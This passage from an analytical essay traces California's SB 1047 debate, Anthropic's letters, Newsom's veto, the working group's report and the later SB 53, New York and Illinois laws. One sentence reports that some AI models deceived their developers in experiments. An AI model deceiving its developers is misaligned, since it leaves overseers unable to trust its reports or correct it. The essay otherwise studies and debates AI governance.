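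In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described a philosophy of speeding up technology while favouring inventions that help people defend themselves. According to Bitcoinist, he also said that if he became convinced that liability rules were not enough, he would support requiring weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep the most powerful AI chips running, so that the world could cut its computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. This would be a much more drastic measure than any in SB 1047.

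Around 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill on 9 September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they called it "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* says that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

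Thirty-seven people are a tiny share of those companies' staff, so the statement does not show what most employees thought. It is better evidence of whether the tests were practical, since many signatories had worked at companies that built such models. The signatories also stood to gain from the bill's protections for employees who reported dangers.

### Anthropic's two letters

In its July letter, Anthropic refused to support the bill as it stood but promised support if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. It objected mainly that the state could seek large penalties for an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Researchers were still working out which precautions were effective, and Anthropic saw a substantial risk that "the bill and state agencies will simply be wrong".

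Anthropic wanted the law to deter catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them. A developer that spent more than $100 million on a model would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what to put in it. The state could step in before a catastrophe only if the company had no plan, failed to follow it, lied about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred and a weakness in the plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had carried out the attack.

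The table compares the main requests with the bill that the legislature passed.

| Anthropic's request in July | Did the enrolled text grant it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit action before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophes | Partly: fines required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
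| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove the references to perjury | Yes |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices | Yes |
| Count fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million, without the percentage |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Partly: lighter rules for contractors |
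| Remove the catch-all for "other grave harms" | No |
| Remove customer checks at computing clusters | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No, still 72 hours |

The third row is relevant to Dean Ball's complaint that the final text gave the safety plan less weight than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's summary of its proposal can be read to mean that the plan would largely decide whether a developer was liable. But in its list of amendments, Anthropic asked only that the plan be "a factor", and the legislature made it one.

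By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic got at least three quarters of what it wanted, weighted by importance. Anthropic put the new text halfway between the old bill and its own version, probably because it gave more weight to the enforcement powers that remained. In its August letter, it pointed out that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction over any part of the bill before any harm occurred. It also worried that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", under rules written by a state agency. An imminent threat was enough for a fine, although Fortune (2024) reported that the amendments meant no company would be punished unless its model harmed the public.

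Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It thought the best part was the requirement that companies publish a safety plan and be honest about it, which it called a major improvement with very little downside. It also expected the threat of liability to make companies invest in the science of reducing risk. It would have preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act in time, because Anthropic thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years.

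Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote when he published the letter, "This isn't an endorsement". This was consistent with Anthropic's position in July, when it promised support only if it got every amendment. Clark's statement did little to protect the company from criticism. Mowshowitz records a call to boycott Anthropic and a warning from Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, that its customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was.

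Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 without reservation about its approach, praising its disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The company had described SB 1047 less harshly to Newsom, telling him that the required safety plans were flexible and that their details were up to each developer. The later criticism fits the bill's July text better than its August text. SB 53 also gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had asked in 2024.

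### A market-friendly case for the bill

People who trust markets usually accept that a company should pay for damage it does to others. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but victims of a disease engineered with a model's help would have had no agreement with its developer. Anthropic told legislators that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage such risks. Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), allowed people to forbid others from exposing them to serious risks, though he thought they should compensate anyone disadvantaged by the ban, which SB 1047 did not do for developers.

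Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators because a company can choose its own safety tests and pay if it was careless, whereas a licensing office has to decide in advance which tests are good enough. Anthropic argued that its plan should therefore appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could ignore, at their own risk, dangers they did not believe in. Aaronson similarly told his readers that if serious harm from AI was a ridiculous idea, they had little to fear from a rule that cost almost nothing unless harm occurred.

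But liability alone does not give a company enough reason to prevent a disaster larger than its assets. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though that is only a fifth of the expected damage.

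This is a good argument for imposing some duties before harm occurs, and it counts against both Anthropic's July proposal and the critics who preferred ordinary lawsuits. Mowshowitz was baffled that a company so worried about catastrophe wanted to rely on deterrence. Anthropic partly saw the problem, since in August it mentioned insurance rules and private regulators as other ways to strengthen incentives.

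Duties that apply before any harm occurs cost money even if no disaster happens. Zvi Mowshowitz considered the benefits of the yearly audit substantial, but granted that one could reasonably say it imposed real costs that would otherwise be unnecessary. He cited a prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of an audit being available for less than $500,000, or half a percent of the computing cost of the cheapest covered model. Very few people had traded in that market, so that probability is little more than an informed guess. Under the bill's thresholds, small companies would not have had to pay for audits in any case.

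Anthropic also answered the comparison with personal computers, which Ball had used against the bill. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. But it argued that an AI system is intelligent and "can in principle be trained" to refuse. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, an article in the newsletter From the New World, compares AI models to motors. It argues that holding motor manufacturers liable for guided bombs might stop some bombs, but would also deprive people of blenders and dialysis machines.

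The better comparison depends on whether the refusals work. A model on a company's own servers can refuse many dangerous requests, which a motor cannot do. Once the weights are public, users can remove the refusals, and the model becomes more like the motor. Anthropic's answer is therefore strongest for companies that, like Anthropic, keep their weights private. For open models, the question is whether to publish a dangerous model at all.

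### The critics on knowledge, incentives and growth

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can collect the knowledge scattered among the people in an economy. Ball made a narrower version of this argument when he wrote that SB 1047 mandated safety standards "that simply do not exist". Anthropic had largely agreed with that point in July. The August amendments partly addressed this problem by letting companies design their own plans, but a court would still have had to decide whether a plan was good enough.

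A commenter on Aaronson's blog argued that even flexible rules could suppress useful experiments. After a disaster, a company's best defence would be that it had done exactly what its competitors did, so every company would adopt much the same safety plan and share any flaw in it. The enrolled text partly supports this argument, because it would have required courts to compare a developer's plan with those of similar developers. But it would also have let a developer benefit from a superior plan, and publishing the plans would have helped outsiders find a common flaw. The danger is real but not unique to SB 1047, since any negligence rule gives companies some reason to copy one another.

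Ball also doubted that companies needed the law to behave well. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he thought it far from certain that Meta, "with its shareholders and its public reputation on the line", would publish a model it knew to be dangerous. Reputation disciplines companies that expect to stay in business, but it works less well against a small chance of an enormous loss, for the same reason that liability does. A company under pressure from competitors may also persuade itself that the chance is smaller than it is. Ball suspected that the bill was really about satisfying the egos of legislators and civil servants, but that suspicion has no bearing on which incentives would have worked.

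Both sides feared that regulation would grow. Ball called SB 1047 a light attack on the foundations of the digital economy and doubted that it would be the last. In a later essay, *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he wrote that regulation accumulates "like brush within a forest" and sometimes needs a controlled burn. Aaronson thought this fear was the only good explanation for the tech leaders' opposition, but he objected that it would count against any AI regulation. He was right, but that does not show the fear is mistaken. Anthropic's August letter provided some evidence for Ball's concern. The company urged California not to "commandeer" the bill for unrelated goals and said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years.

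Mowshowitz replied that blocking a mild law would bring a harsher one, because legislators would write the next one in a panic after a disaster. He saw no plausible way that rejecting SB 1047 would make a better bill likely. By the critics' standards, he was wrong about California, which passed the lighter SB 53 a year later. The federal government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 was closer to what he feared, but it relied on export controls that would have existed whether or not Newsom signed the bill.

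Ball's later essay also weakens the case of critics who said existing law was enough. He wrote that existing law is often "confusing, overbroad, overeager", and that he would like to delete entire areas of it. If he is right, relying on existing law would not necessarily keep AI lightly regulated.

### Ball's concession

Ball had conceded that, if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". In the scenario he had in mind, publishing a model's weights might also be too risky because anyone could remove the safeguards, but a company such as Meta might publish them anyway.

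Ball thought the bill would probably make AI worse, and he was not confident that it would make AI safer. But his conditions depend on what models can do and how companies behave, which evidence could settle. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, accepted that people who expected no catastrophic harm from AI had a good reason to oppose it. To that extent, the two men disagreed about facts rather than the proper role of government.

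Better evidence would not have fully settled the dispute between Mowshowitz and Ball, because they also disagreed in principle about whether developers should risk needless restrictions or other people should risk harm when the danger is uncertain. If both had put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years at 2 percent, Mowshowitz would probably have thought that ample reason for a law this mild, since he believed that a government facing such rapid progress could act only too early or too late. Ball could have accepted the same estimate and still opposed the bill, because he wanted a high burden of proof before the state departed from permissionless innovation, and he did not think forecasts could meet it.

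Other opponents relied much more on principle. Mike Knoop had opposed the bill because he did not want anything to slow progress towards human-level AI. He softened once he decided that it would do nothing, but he would still have opposed a version that had any effect. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, wrote that a law like SB 1047 two years earlier would have prevented all the recent progress in AI. He was wrong, because no known model from those two years had crossed the bill's compute threshold. But he might not have changed his mind if corrected, since he also objected to California creating any "template to slow things down".

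## The veto message and how free-market critics received it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) adopted some of the many reasons opponents had given him, did not mention others, and rejected two that were very important to free-market critics.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by their actual risks. He argued that a law covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could turn out to be equally or more dangerous.

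Newsom was right that small models might become dangerous, as the cheap but capable models of 2025 suggest. His claim that the bill could give the public a false sense of security is less convincing. Most people don't think cars are harmless just because lorry drivers need a special licence, and a gap in a safety law is usually a reason to extend the law.

Newsom also complained that the bill applied regardless of where a system was deployed and whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This objection is close to Adam Thierer's rule that the law should govern what AI does. The bill's duties concerned the risk of catastrophe from the model as a whole. A covered model used only to answer questions about lost parcels would therefore have needed the same safety protocol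 as one used in a laboratory, but the bill set no standards for answering those questions.

Mowshowitz, who went through the message line by line, replied that a developer who releases a general-purpose model has little control over how people use it, and none once the weights are public. Rules about uses would make hospitals more careful, but terrorists would ignore them. Newsom's approach therefore suits problems such as biased hiring software much better than the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

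Newsom's last reason was a lack of evidence. He wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably meaning a study of how models' abilities and dangers were changing. He contrasted the bill with the evidence-based work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Yet the bill as passed required developers to consider that institute's guidance, and required a state agency to revise the compute thresholds every year in light of the scientific literature. It did not require an official study of the danger before developers' duties began.

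In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that his bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd", arguing that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write it. Their involvement shows that the bill had expert support, but doesn't establish that it was based on evidence.

### What he rejected and what he left out

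Free-market critics liked two passages much less. In the first, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". In the second, he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

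| Free-market objection | Newsom's response |
|---|---|
| Compute and cost are poor measures of danger | Adopted |
| The law should regulate uses, not models | Adopted |
| The bill would hold back innovation | Adopted, without details |
| The evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak | Partly adopted: he wanted better evidence but saw a real problem |
| Government should wait for harm before acting | Rejected |
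| Only the federal government should regulate advanced models | Rejected |
| The bill threatened open models | Not mentioned |
| Developers should not be liable for users' crimes | Not mentioned |
| A new state regulator would expand | Not mentioned, though he described the Board of Frontier Models |
| The bill favoured large companies | Not mentioned |
| Startups would leave California | Not mentioned |

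His silence on open models is surprising because less than two weeks earlier he had said publicly that the bill might have a chilling effect, particularly on open source.

Taken at face value, Newsom's reasoning supports more regulation than SB 1047 contained. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, and everyday uses matter, a consistent law would cover the startups that the bill exempted and the businesses that use their products. Newsom had just signed a law of roughly this kind, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners. According to Mowshowitz, it makes no exception for open models. It also has no minimum size and covers substantial modifications of existing models. A startup that spent $10,000 fine-tuning an open model for Californians could have had duties under AB 2013 but none under SB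 1047.

Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" dominate AI instead of big technology companies. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, pointed out that Newsom had objected to the bill's exemption for small models.

### Four kinds of approval

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, said pragmatism had prevailed. He quoted Newsom's remarks about innovation and keeping pace with technology, but not his call for proactive guardrails or his defence of a California-only approach. Thierer expected the federal government to take the lead on advanced models. He thought other states were more likely to copy a Colorado law of May 2024, which requires impact assessments to prevent AI systems from discriminating. He warned that such assessments would be expensive.

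That warning shows that he did not accept a law just because it regulated uses of AI. Colorado's law follows his rule by governing how organisations use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. He still objected because it requires precautions before anyone has shown that a particular system does harm.

ITIF vice president Daniel Castro called the veto the right decision but said the veto message's line about a California-only approach was "misguided". He wanted Congress to override state AI laws before they became a patchwork, and warned that California might not show the same restraint next time. He praised the narrow laws on deepfakes and digital likenesses that Newsom had signed that month as a better model. Three days after the veto, a federal judge blocked most of one of them, AB 2839, on free speech grounds.

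Andrew Ng was the critic most pleased by the veto, writing "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He added that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. He quoted Newsom's demand for evidence to support his view that the bill rested on science fiction, though Newsom had said that the risks were real. Ng also thanked the people he thought had defeated the bill, including Martin Casado of a16z, who had organised community efforts against it, and Fei-Fei Li, who with her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians". His list confirms that the opposition was well organised, but it does not show that the opposition changed the governor's mind.

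The full veto message worried Dean Ball. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he called the veto wise because the bill had attempted too much at once, but he noted that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session and clearly intended to sign more. Ball feared "use-based" regulation, which at its most extreme would mean government rules for every industrial use of AI. Milder versions cover only "high-stakes" uses, but he thought American officials applied that label to practically everything valuable. He wrote that they count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure. Companies seeking contracts with California already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

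He also asked AI safety campaigners not to take revenge by allying with unions and opponents of misinformation in a general campaign against AI. He thought most of the campaigners supported technology but were wrong about this bill.

Mowshowitz agreed with Ball about the danger of use-based rules, although they had disagreed about SB 1047. He predicted that such rules would resemble the European Union's AI Act, with a growing list of duties for ordinary businesses, and would do nothing about catastrophes. He wrote that opponents who had asked for them were setting up "one of the biggest regulatory own goals in history".

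### Doubts about the stated reasons

Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and said he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to amend it. The complaint is fair, because a governor who wanted a broader bill could have asked Wiener for one.

Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom would have signed a broader bill. He suggested that Newsom had worried about the industry, given in to lobbying or acted to help his presidential ambitions, but allowed that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill harmful. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists". Ball thought Newsom had probably timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people were paying attention. These are guesses by outsiders, none of whom offered direct evidence of what Newsom was thinking.

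If Newsom did want little attention, the bill's popularity may explain why. Earlier polling by the AI Policy Institute had found 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against. The institute then ran a new poll with wording that Ball helped to write, and found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against, with a majority of Republicans in favour. Biased questions therefore do not explain the bill's popularity, though most voters had probably given it little thought.

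Mowshowitz also looked for signs that investors had feared the bill. He saw no notable change in the share prices of large technology companies on 17 September, when the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket, or on the Monday after the veto. If SB 1047 had threatened to cripple AI development, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia should have risen when the bill's chances fell. The steady prices are good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. They are little evidence about startups, whose shares are not publicly traded, and a few million dollars in compliance costs would not noticeably affect the share price of a company worth trillions.

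### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes and Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, would help California develop AI guardrails. Li had campaigned against SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had reason to be suspicious. But the reviewers of the group's draft included Lawrence Lessig and Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, as well as Ion Stoica, who had opposed it.

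*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whose final version appeared on 17 June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It argued that lawmakers should consider predictions, simulations and tests as well as harm that has already happened. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without watching one explode. This position on evidence differs from the strict free-market one.

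They also described what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and the company reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Some models had deceived their developers in experiments. These findings are closer to the "known facts" that Ball had asked for than anything available in August 2024. However, they do not show that an amateur could make a virus with a model's help, since making one takes more than answers to hard virology questions.

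The group accepted some of the critics' arguments. It told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. It thought existing agencies might be able to handle many newly discovered problems without special powers over AI. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and wrote that officials should be ready to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as update its value.

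Most of its advice concerned transparency. On one index, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks. The group therefore favoured published safety information, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting incidents. It called this approach "trust but verify", a phrase Kohler and Klaus (2024) had also used, in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, for the part of SB 1047 they most wanted later bills to keep. Klaus later helped write the report.

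The group's comparison with seat belts is less convincing. Car makers resisted belts, and in 1984 about 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws that made people wear them, yet belts save thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful. But engineers could show in crash tests that belts worked, while AI developers had no equally dependable safeguard in 2025. This is a reason to require disclosure before requiring particular precautions.

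### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

Wiener turned the group's advice into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate approved an early version 37–0, before he added the main safety provisions. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate's final vote on 13 September 2025 was 29–8, almost the same as the 30–9 vote for SB 1047. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly one year after the veto.

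The right-hand column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm at issue | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage from specified causes, or comparable harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
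| Safety plan | Before training; must satisfy reasonable care | Published framework covering ten topics; the developer chooses the precautions |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; a transparency report is due by the time of release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
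| Use inside the company | Same ban as for release, except for training and evaluation | Regular summaries of risk assessments go to the state |
| Fines | Up to 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent; only for harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, with some protection for contractors' staff | Mainly employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
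| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Yes | None |
| CalCompute | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own framework, but no court decides whether the framework is good enough. If the developer finds a commitment inconvenient, it can change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. This removes the uncertainty about "reasonable care" that critics had complained of, but it also allows a company with a weak plan to comply with the law.

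SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few ways. Spending little on training does not exempt a developer, and the state can fine a developer before anyone is in danger. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

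Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and ignoring where they were deployed, but SB 53 does the same. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law. The overlap gives some support to those who doubted Newsom's explanation of the veto, because the two bills differ far more in how much they require of developers than in which models they cover. A more generous reading is that a crude threshold matters less when crossing it triggers a duty to publish documents than when it could lead to a ban on release. That would have been a sensible argument in 2024, but Newsom did not make it.

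In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) said that the bill built on the working group's report and asked the legislature to align it with any federal standards that were at least as protective. The law already lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, and it stops Californian cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic AI risk. These provisions address part of Castro's worry about a patchwork, though he had wanted Congress to stop the states from acting at all.

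### How the critics judged SB 53

SB 53 divided the opponents of SB 1047. Ball welcomed it. So did Li, who said in a joint statement with Chayes and Cuéllar that it moved California towards the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Chamber of Progress as an opponent of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

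SB 53 lets state officials receive reports, recommend changes to the law and sue for fines, but they cannot approve or forbid a model. The R Street Institute was therefore wrong to claim, in *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor*, that SB 53 gives state agencies "broad authority to unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe". The institute argued more convincingly that California's rules would in practice govern companies across the country, since few large developers would give up the state's customers.

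The same article described new Californian laws on children's use of chatbots and on pricing algorithms as part of AI's "death by a thousand cuts". These laws partly bore out Ball's warning about use-based rules. Mowshowitz had expected such rules to take the place of a law on advanced models, but California passed both.

### New York and Illinois

The day after the signing, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that other states might use the law as a template unless Washington overrode them. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which added the yearly outside audits that California had dropped.

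Thierer had hoped that other states would not copy California's attempt to regulate advanced models, but New York and Illinois copied the milder law that followed it. Their laws both take effect at the start of 2027, so large developers will soon have to obey three versions. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047.
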